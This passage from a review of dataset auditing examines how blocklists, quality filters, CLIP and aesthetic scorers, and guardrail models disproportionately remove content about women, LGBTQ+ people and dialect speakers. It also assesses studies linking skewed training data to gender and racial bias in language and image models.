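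These drawbacks matter less when the data are sensitive and the community is small, as with MAGES, and more when the material is already public and the language is widely spoken. There are also intermediate options. Meta's two datasets in Sheppard and colleagues' audit may be used to test models but not to train them, so researchers can look for failures without the voices being used to build a product. Mehta and colleagues recommend community-led collection that stays open, and cite Masakhane, a network that builds resources for African languages.

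People can contribute to a dataset without gaining control over it. When Common Crawl announced its Web Languages Project, it wrote that content in a language ultimately belongs to that language's community, and it asked speakers to suggest websites to crawl. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses. The project may well help small languages, and Common Crawl respects a website's instructions to keep crawlers out. But people can suggest sites they don't own, and neither they nor the community have a say in how developers use the archive.

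Written conditions are also often lost as developers repeatedly repackage datasets. Longpre and colleagues found that the licences of speech datasets restricted commercial use for 26% of the hours, while the terms of the original sources restricted it for 78%. MAGES reduces this risk by requiring people to ask for the recordings, though its researchers still have to trust those who receive them.

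## Checking whom the filters remove

A group can be scarce in a dataset because few web pages mention it or because a filter removed most of the pages that do. The finished dataset looks the same in both cases. To find out which happened, an auditor has to run the filter on the raw data, label the kept and discarded items by group, and compare removal rates.

If a group makes up a share *p* of the raw data, and the filter removes a proportion *r* of its items and *q* of all other items, the group's share afterwards is

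*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

Suppose the group's share before filtering, *p*, is 10%. If the filter removes 42% of the group's items and 6.2% of the rest, the share falls to 6.4%. If it removes 0.9% and 0.3%, it still removes the group's items at three times the rate of the rest, but the share falls only to 9.95%. An audit should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio between them.

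*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers had not released working code for their filters. C4 is an exception. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* published three versions of it: 1.1 billion English documents before cleaning, 395 million after every step except the blocklist, and 365 million after the blocklist.

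### The C4 blocklist

The blocklist came from a project to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes slurs, but also the word "sex". A single listed word is enough to remove a whole document. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. The rule is therefore more likely to remove long texts, whatever their subject.

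To find out what the removed documents contained, the researchers sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity words and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each kind and a document's removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed documents for "lesbian" and 50 for "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, the margins of error are about 11 and 13 percentage points.

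However, most of the removed documents that the auditors read were offensive or sexual, so the blocklist was partly working as intended. A high removal rate can mean that a filter removes harmless text about a group, or that the web contains a lot of harmful text about that group. To distinguish between these, an auditor needs to know what share of the *harmless* documents about the group the filter removes. Suppose 1,000 documents mention lesbians, the filter removes 400, and 22% of the removed documents are harmless. If all 600 remaining documents are harmless, the filter has removed 88 of 688 harmless documents, or 13%. That is much lower than the overall removal rate of 40%, but it would still be a serious loss if the figure for other groups were 2%.

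The researchers sorted documents by dialect, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. Of the remaining documents, it labelled 0.07% African American English.

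### Does the classifier recognise the dialect?

Four years later, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) checked these labels. Three linguistically trained native speakers of African American English judged 1,054 C4 texts that the same classifier had picked out. They recognised features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts in which they recognised no such features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

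The 42% is therefore the removal rate for documents that the classifier associates with Black neighbourhoods on Twitter, and most of these documents may not be in African American English. Rap lyrics and lists of search terms probably contain more swear words than ordinary conversation, so the rate for everyday African American English could be much lower. Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he running", and found all of them less often after the blocklist was applied. This is some evidence that the blocklist does remove the dialect, though lyrics have the same grammar. A better test would be to calculate the removal rate only for texts in which the native speakers recognised the dialect.

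Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Among web documents that the classifier had labelled African American or White-aligned with a probability of at least 0.8, 13 of the filters gave lower average scores to those labelled African American. But the native speakers had recognised the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts in that probability range, so the lower scores may have been due to lists of search terms. On texts of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than both tweets and rap lyrics. That comparison had no White-aligned texts, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

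### Whose writing counts as high quality

Many developers also use a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble text they consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random pages in Common Crawl. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, because the original was not public. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles carry no information about their authors, so the researchers matched each school's postcode with census data.

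Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to count as high quality. The study measured wealth and education by area, so it cannot show that the filter rates richer students' articles higher within a school. All the newspapers used the same website template, and the sample leaves out schools without the money or staff to run a website.

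Subject matter strongly affects the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and style. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The difference between schools may therefore come partly from what their students write about and at what length. Even so, a developer who uses the filter still gets more text from wealthier areas. The scores also didn't match other ideas of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sites.

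*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses the pages on which people introduce themselves to study how English-language and quality filters treat their websites. This avoids guessing an author's identity from dialect or from location, such as a postcode, which is a crude guide to who someone is. However, it leaves out everyone who publishes online without such a page.

Quality filters can change a dataset's composition far more than toxicity filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The table combines the study's figures by gender for five of the filters.

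| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (the C4 blocklist) | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier (from the Dolma dataset) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to popular web articles | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

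Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women rarer in the data. The effect is consistent but tiny, and the quality filters have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The experiment probably understates the effect of a real blocklist, because it removed single sentences, whereas C4's makers removed whole documents. Averages also hide losses in particular occupations. Among Western women, pornographic actors lost the most mentions, though theirs was not one of the five most common occupations in the data.

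A quality filter also cannot replace a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The filter based on web articles kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

### CLIP filtering in DataComp

*Who's in and who's out?* uses the same design for images. It studies DataComp, a research project whose makers published 12.8 billion raw image-caption pairs as well as a filtered dataset. The standard filtering rule keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The auditors inferred who or what each pair was about from the caption, the image and the website.

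The filter removed pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured pairs relating to Western countries. Some of the groups it removed more often were already rare, a combination the auditors call exclusion amplification. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the raw pairs, and the filter keeps 30% of all pairs but only 20% of that group's, the group's share falls to 3.3%.

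A filter that removes older women and younger men may partly explain why the women in LAION-5B are younger than the men. But the raw web may already have the same pattern, and nobody can check this for LAION-5B without its unfiltered image-text pairs.

One possible reason for the differences is that CLIP gives higher scores to captions that name what is in the picture than to captions like a family's "Grandma's big day". Stock photo sites and American and British news sites usually use captions that name what is shown, and they passed the filter at much higher rates than average. OpenAI also trained CLIP on English text, so an accurate caption in Tamil could score badly. To find out how often the filter wrongly discards pairs, people could check whether the caption fits the picture in a few hundred discarded pairs from each group.

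### Scoring images for visual appeal

Developers of image generators often apply another filter, which keeps pictures that a model predicts people will like. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images from about 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions on these. Many researchers use a smaller set of about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5.

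In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the captions in the strict selection with those in the larger one. Images whose captions mention women were more likely to score at least 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The strict selection has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary". These differences make it more plausible that a filter for visual appeal helped produce the balance between men and women in MONET. But the larger selection already excluded images scoring below 4.5, so the audit covers only the last part of the filtering.

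Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of these came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. They describe this as an imperial gaze. But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, nor did any medieval ones, and Asian art had the most high scores of any department because of its Japanese woodblock prints. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of pots, statues and armour, which accounts for at least part of the result. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography competition.

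Comparing different pictures cannot show whether a scorer responds to the people in them or to the lighting, the camera and the setting. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) therefore took 210 photographs of real faces, made the skin lighter or darker in steps while leaving the rest of each picture unchanged, and ran four scorers on every version.

The LAION predictor gave its highest scores to pictures close to the original and lower ones to versions with lighter or darker skin. To check whether skin mattered, Xu changed the brightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts. The penalty was 0.81 times as large as the one for changing the skin, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.19, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. The predictor apparently penalises signs of editing anywhere in the picture. PickScore, another scorer, behaved similarly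 in this test, but the other two scorers showed no clear preference for the original.

The same experiment on 54 computer-generated faces would have misled an auditor. The LAION predictor gave much higher scores to the generated faces with darker skin, but among real faces it scored those with lighter skin higher, and the gap was less than a sixth as large. Many audits rely on generated faces because they are easy to vary.

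Xu's result is compatible with the finding about captions that mention women, because Xu changed only skin lightness, and perceived race or gender depends on much more than that. Xu also cites an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched pictures of people from different groups, in which two of the same four scorers ranked White people highest. Filtering for image quality can also harm a group indirectly. If most pictures from a region come from cheap phones, a filter for sharp photographs will remove many of them, even if skin colour has no effect on its scores.

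### Four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared filters for training data with guardrails, which are models that block unsafe text while a chatbot is in use. They searched the sentences of 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for gender and nationality terms, and for named people whose gender and birthplace are in Wikidata. The filters were the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase slur list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

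The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. It omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Sentences mentioning | C4 blocklist | Slur list | Dolma classifier | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
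| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues call this epistemic erasure, because developers may remove text about a group before training and then block similar text when people use the model.

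### Why these are not removal rates

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates do not show that the C4 blocklist removes three quarters of what the web contains about transgender people. In the raw samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier examined, the same blocklist flagged 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions of named people, depending on gender and origin.

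Looking only at flagged sentences can also make a blocklist seem to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention each group, and the blocklist flags 200 for each, or 2%. The other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group and 200 more about the second. The blocklist then accounts for 200 of the 250 flagged sentences about the first group (80%) and 200 of the 400 about the second (50%). These percentages are close to the published ones for transgender and cisgender people, but in this example the blocklist flags both groups at the same rate, and the filters together remove more text about the second.

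The published rates also do not quite fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. Either the sample includes sentences without a flag, or the researchers used different thresholds to select the sentences and to calculate the rates.

The finding about women has independent support, since the blocklist also removed more mentions of women than of men in the raw samples. The finding about transgender people has no such check, but it is plausible because medical and legal texts about them often use the word "sex", which is on the blocklist. To confirm it, the researchers would need to publish how many of all the sentences they collected mention each group, and how many of those each system flagged.

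The rates for Central America need a different explanation. The sentences about the region are probably not varied, because 99.3% of them contain a sexual word. The slur list and the toxicity classifier flagged hardly any of them, so they are probably sexual but not hostile, like an advert or a list of video categories. The researchers used United Nations regions, which place Mexico in Central America, and "Mexican" is a likely word in such lists. The high rate for Eastern Asia fits this explanation too.

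Many of the sentences may also come from the same few websites. A rate of 0.2% for the slur list implies at least 400 sentences. If hundreds of them came from one advertising template, that would explain why almost all of them got the same result. The confidence intervals for these rates are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so they would not reveal this. Stranisci and colleagues do not explain the result, but counting the websites and reading 50 of the sentences would probably settle the question.

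### What the two annotators would keep

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. These figures make both kinds of system look worse than they are on ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and in such cases at least one system must be wrong.

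The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. If both removed the same share, each would have removed about 17% of the sentences, and they would have agreed on removing about 9%. They would then have kept about 83% of the whole sample if one particular student decided what to remove, or about 91% if both had to agree. The share of filter-flagged sentences that they kept falls within that range, so in this sample a flag barely predicted what the students wanted to remove.

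Their reasons show how hard the decisions were. They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information, including one flagged by Dolma's classifier about examining warts, and 54 because they expressed a political view. They would have removed 41 sentences, such as an advert for webcam performers, for treating sex workers as commodities, but kept 22, such as an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, so that sex workers remained visible. Two people cannot represent the range of opinion on such cases, and Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass.

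### Weighing harmful text against lost text

Leaving out the filters would not solve the problem. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged a larger share of texts inappropriate or stereotyping before the C4 blocklist was applied than afterwards, though they hardly agreed with one another on these two questions. Filters also miss a good deal of harmful material. Each guardrail classed between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences as unsafe out of 257,210 that none of the four filters had flagged. Most hateful captions in LAION-2B-en accompany pictures that pass the safety filter.

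According to Stranisci and colleagues' summary, Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) that toxicity filtering made models produce less unsafe text but perform worse on benchmarks. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that the models also became worse at recognising toxic text, a drawback for developers who want to use them for moderation.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model on some toxic text makes it represent toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so the toxicity is easier to suppress afterwards. The experiments used small models, and the benefit depends on the developer making that correction. Anyone who downloads an uncorrected model still gets the toxicity. The argument also doesn't justify keeping illegal images or private photographs.

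Instead of deleting a whole document, developers can remove only the flagged passage, which would have saved much of the long medical and legal text that C4 lost. They can also tag harmful text and decide later how to use it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 did this. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* advises against blocklists altogether, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where. A classifier can take context into account, but it may reproduce the prejudices of the people who labelled its training data.

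To choose between these options, a developer needs to know what share of the harmful text and what share of the harmless text about each group the filter removes at each threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold raises the share of harmful text removed from 80% to 90% for every group, but raises the share of harmless text removed from 1% to 2% for most groups and from 5% to 20% for text about gay people. That loss would barely affect an overall accuracy figure, because so little of the text is about gay people. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a word list for filtering also publish how often it flags text about different groups.

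## Testing how far skewed data explain skewed models

Counts of pictured engineers and crime captions matter mainly if skewed data cause a similar skew in models. Otherwise, a developer could ignore the share of women among the engineers and work only on the finished model.

Researchers have tested this claim in several ways. The cheapest is to check, over many words, whether the data and the model are skewed in the same direction. Other tests compare models trained on different datasets, or follow one model through the stages of its training. Changing the data and retraining the model gives the best evidence of cause, but it is expensive, so few researchers have done it with large models.

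### Comparing data and models word by word

Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", to compare LAION-400M with models. Each word occurs at least 100 times in the dataset. For each word, they took the images that have the word in their caption and show only men or only women. The word's skew in the data is the share of these images that show women.

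They measured the same word's skew in OpenCLIP, a family of open copies of CLIP, some of which had LAION-400M as training data. They took a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men, and calculated how close the model places the word *c* to each set:

*d*(*c*) = [mean of cos(*x*, *c*) over *F* − mean of cos(*y*, *c*) over *M*] / standard deviation of cos(*w*, *c*) over *F* and *M* together

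Suppose pictures of women score 0.235 on average with "nurse", pictures of men score 0.225, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then *d* is 0.5, so the model places "nurse" half a standard deviation closer to women.

They then fitted a straight line through the words and calculated *R*², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. *R*² was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for Hamidieh and colleagues' list of potentially biased words, which includes many adjectives that also describe things other than people. A curved line improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

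For Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each of two versions and counted the women in them. *R*² was 0.64 and 0.63. The training images came from LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a proxy for them here. The generator also processes prompts with part of OpenAI's CLIP, so some of its skew may come from OpenAI's undisclosed data.

The results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions combine the words with pictures of people who are not White. Hamidieh and colleagues found that CLIP models returned mostly Middle Eastern men for "terrorist", and that the same stereotype appears in a dataset used to train such models. But they checked the data only for examples of biases they had already found in the models, so their evidence is much weaker than a correlation over thousands of words.

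### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

Girrbach and colleagues write that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias in the models. This figure is an *R*², which describes only the differences between words, so it does not mean that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data. Suppose women are 80% of the nurses, 50% of the journalists and 25% of the engineers in a dataset, and a model trained on it draws women as 65%, 35% and 10% of those occupations. The line fits perfectly and *R*² is 1, even though the model has made every occupation 15 percentage points more male.

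A model may also share a dataset's skew because both reflect the world. Most nurses are women, and most large collections of pictures probably reflect that. A model trained on a different collection would learn the same association, so LAION-400M would predict that model's bias fairly well too. An auditor could test this by repeating the comparison with OpenAI's own CLIP, which was trained on different data. If LAION-400M predicted the skew of OpenAI's model just as well, the correlation would be poor evidence about the effect of this particular dataset.

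The choice of test pictures also affects the correlation. If the women in LAION's pictures are often in kitchens and the men in workshops, CLIP may match "cook" with the kitchen instead of the woman. CausalFaces, a set of face pictures, largely avoids this problem, so its weaker correlation is probably a better guide than the one from LAION's own pictures. However, errors in the automatic gender labels could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

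### Apparent amplification

A model that reproduces the skew in its data is bad enough, but several researchers have reported that models make it worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and *G* the percentage in the generated images, amplification is

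*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

In their example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model draws. *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

They generated 500 pictures per occupation for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions mention the occupation. On average, the generated pictures amplified the gender imbalance by 12.57 points. But unlike the prompts, more than half of the captions state the person's gender, and people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women include a gender word, compared with 30% of those for men. The remaining captions, which most resemble the prompts, therefore accompany a larger share of men than the full set of mechanic pictures contains.

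Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the two kinds of text more alike in steps:

| Texts compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts and random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts and the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts and the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

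When prompted with the training captions, the model produced images with almost the same proportions as the training images. This is good evidence that it had learned the pattern in its data and added little to it. For captions without gender words, the remaining amplification was 2.05 points, so the model may still exaggerate the pattern slightly when it has to infer gender.

The finding is less reassuring for users, who rarely write prompts that look like captions. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a smaller share of women than the dataset has among its engineers. Wording also matters a good deal. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the number of women an audit counts, but may have little effect on prompts that don't mention gender.

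### Larger datasets and the label "criminal"

Developers have trained models of the same design on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, so the models can be compared directly. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested such models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people pictured wear identical grey T-shirts, have neutral expressions and identified their own race and gender from a short list. The models had to match each portrait with one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person.

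In the largest design, ViT-L, moving from the smaller dataset to the larger one raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B designs, the probability fell by 20% and 47%. Mozilla Foundation (2024), which Birhane advises, announced that models trained on larger datasets are more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. The results for the smaller designs conflict with this as a general rule.

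The study covers 14 models, but only one ViT-L model had trained on the larger dataset. The study compares it with two others, which appear to be copies saved one pass apart in the same training run. The result for ViT-L therefore comes from only two training runs, which differed in more than their data. Judging by the file names, the newer model processed about 32 billion pairs during training, counting repeats, and the older one about 13 billion. Longer training could explain part of the change.

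The test also magnifies small differences. If *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between a portrait and label *j*, the label's probability is

*p*ⱼ = exp(100*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100*s*ₖ)

With only two labels, scores of 0.20 and 0.21 become probabilities of 27% and 73%. Replacing "human being" with a synonym might easily move a score by 0.01. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels could reverse the results, and that they had no control over settings such as the number of training passes. They still attribute the harm directly to the larger dataset, which seems too strong. The size of the effect also evidently depends on the set-up. In their 2023 version of the test, on a single design, the average score for "criminal" nearly tripled for Black men, from 0.22 to 0.65.

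The differences between groups are more consistent. All the models gave Black and Latino people a higher probability of "criminal" than White and Asian people, whichever dataset they were trained on. For one ViT-B model trained on LAION-400M, the figures were 66% for Black people, 52% for Latino people, 37% for White people and 24% for Asian people. Crime words in that dataset's captions show the same split between groups. A model that had learned from the captions would behave like this, but four groups are too few to test the connection.

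Where the data come from may matter more than how much there is. *Size ≠ Fairness* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP on balanced sets of faces. Expanding the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs doubled OpenCLIP's gender bias. Enlarging the model reduced gender bias in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP. A later version of the paper, *Data Matters Most*, also covers OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which is about as large as OpenAI's collection, so the two sources can be compared at similar sizes.

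According to Girrbach and colleagues' summary, OpenCLIP had the stronger gender and racial skew, which suggests that what the data contain matters more than how much there is. This is hard to test further without access to OpenAI's dataset.

Models trained on larger datasets may also learn subtler prejudices. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models for the human habit of judging strangers' characters from their faces. The more data a model had trained on, the more closely the structure of its judgements resembled that of human judgements.

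### From pretraining to the finished language model

OLMo's developers release the models' training data and copies of the models from several stages of training, so researchers can trace a skew from the data to the models' answers. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024) for the first OLMo model and its pretraining data, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

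They then collected more than three million responses from three versions of the model, using neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber ...", along with flattering and unflattering ones. The first version had only been pretrained. The second had also been fine-tuned on example conversations, and the third had been trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how far the split between men and women is from equal. A score of 0.25 means a 75% to 25% split in either direction.

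| Sector | Dolma | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model followed its data closely but exaggerated the shortage of women. After preference training, the average returned to 0.25, the same as in Dolma, but the model now over-represented women in most occupations. Comparing only the two averages would wrongly suggest that the finished model reproduces its pretraining data.

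Some of the base model's amplification may come from the way Thaler and colleagues counted. They discarded responses that contained both male and female words, but they describe no such rule for Dolma. Suppose every text has three gendered words, each with an independent 75% chance of being male. About 42% of the texts would be entirely male and 1.6% entirely female. After discarding the mixed texts, 96% of the remainder would be male, although only 75% of the words are. The real effect must be smaller, because the gendered words in a text usually refer to the same person. Applying one rule to both data and responses would remove the doubt. The comparison also has the problem that Seshadri and colleagues identified, because the prompts don't mention gender and many sentences in Dolma do.

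Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the exercise with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They prompted the model to write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender, then used another model to infer it from each story. When they tested this method on stories whose prompts did specify the gender, the inference was correct 90.5% of the time.

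| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

Odds are the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its opposite, so tripling them does not triple the share. Multiplying the base model's odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, and a 10% share to about 26%. Post-training raised the share of women in nearly every occupation, but the stereotypes remained because the order of the occupations hardly changed. At the end, secretaries and nurses were the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least.

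The intervals overlap so much that the second and third stages may have added little. The first step has a different weakness, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. Thaler and colleagues also changed the form of the prompt between the base model and the later ones. In both studies, part of the apparent effect of fine-tuning could come from the change in prompt.

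Women appeared in more of the stories but were not portrayed more fully. When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women became slightly more varied after fine-tuning, but after the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's.

### Fine-tuning data that lean the other way

OLMo 3's fine-tuning data do not strongly favour women, as they would if models simply copied the proportions in their latest training data. Female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%, making up about 52% of the gendered words, and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the word counts nor the occupation pairings explain the shift. Thaler and colleagues found something similar in the older model, whose fine-tuning data were 61% male.

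The fine-tuning data may still have had an effect, since a total across two million varied examples may be the wrong measure. A request for a story about an invented carpenter has little in common with a coding question or a request to summarize a news article. An audit of only the examples with invented characters might find many more women. It would apply Seshadri and colleagues' lesson to text by comparing the model's answers with the training examples most like the task.

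Preference training can also shift a model towards women when female words are not in the majority. In the preference data for the older model, the accepted answers leaned male by an average of 12.8% and the rejected answers by 20.4%. This kind of training rewards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women. An audit of preference data should therefore measure the difference between accepted and rejected answers, as well as the total.

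The two models also differed before any post-training. The first OLMo under-represented women in most occupations, while OLMo 3 made its characters women more often than their share of the US workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues counted only the fine-tuning data, so their study cannot show whether the newer pretraining text is less male or whether asking for stories produces more female characters.

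### Retraining on changed data

An experiment can separate the effect of the data from other differences between models, which correlations cannot do. Trhlik and colleagues trained small language models on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, then changed the text in various ways and trained again. Each run took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. To measure bias, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not, and counted how often it scored the stereotypical one higher.

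In one experiment, researchers copied every sentence containing a gendered word, swapped the gender, and added the copies to the corpus. This balanced the corpus but also made it 59% larger, so they trained a control model on the original text plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. Repeating the experiment from four random starting points gave much the same result.

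Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, also reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. This comparison is less conclusive, because toxic sentences probably mention women and minorities more often than harmless ones do, and the model may have become less biased because it was trained on less text about these groups. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups. Bias fell surprisingly little when another language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, which presumably kept most of those mentions.

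These experiments are the clearest demonstrations that changing a text dataset changes a model's bias. But the models are far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The tests also measure which ready-made sentences a model prefers, which may not predict how it would treat a job applicant. Trhlik and colleagues themselves recommend using small models to find promising methods, which developers would then have to confirm on large ones.

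### What rebalancing fixes

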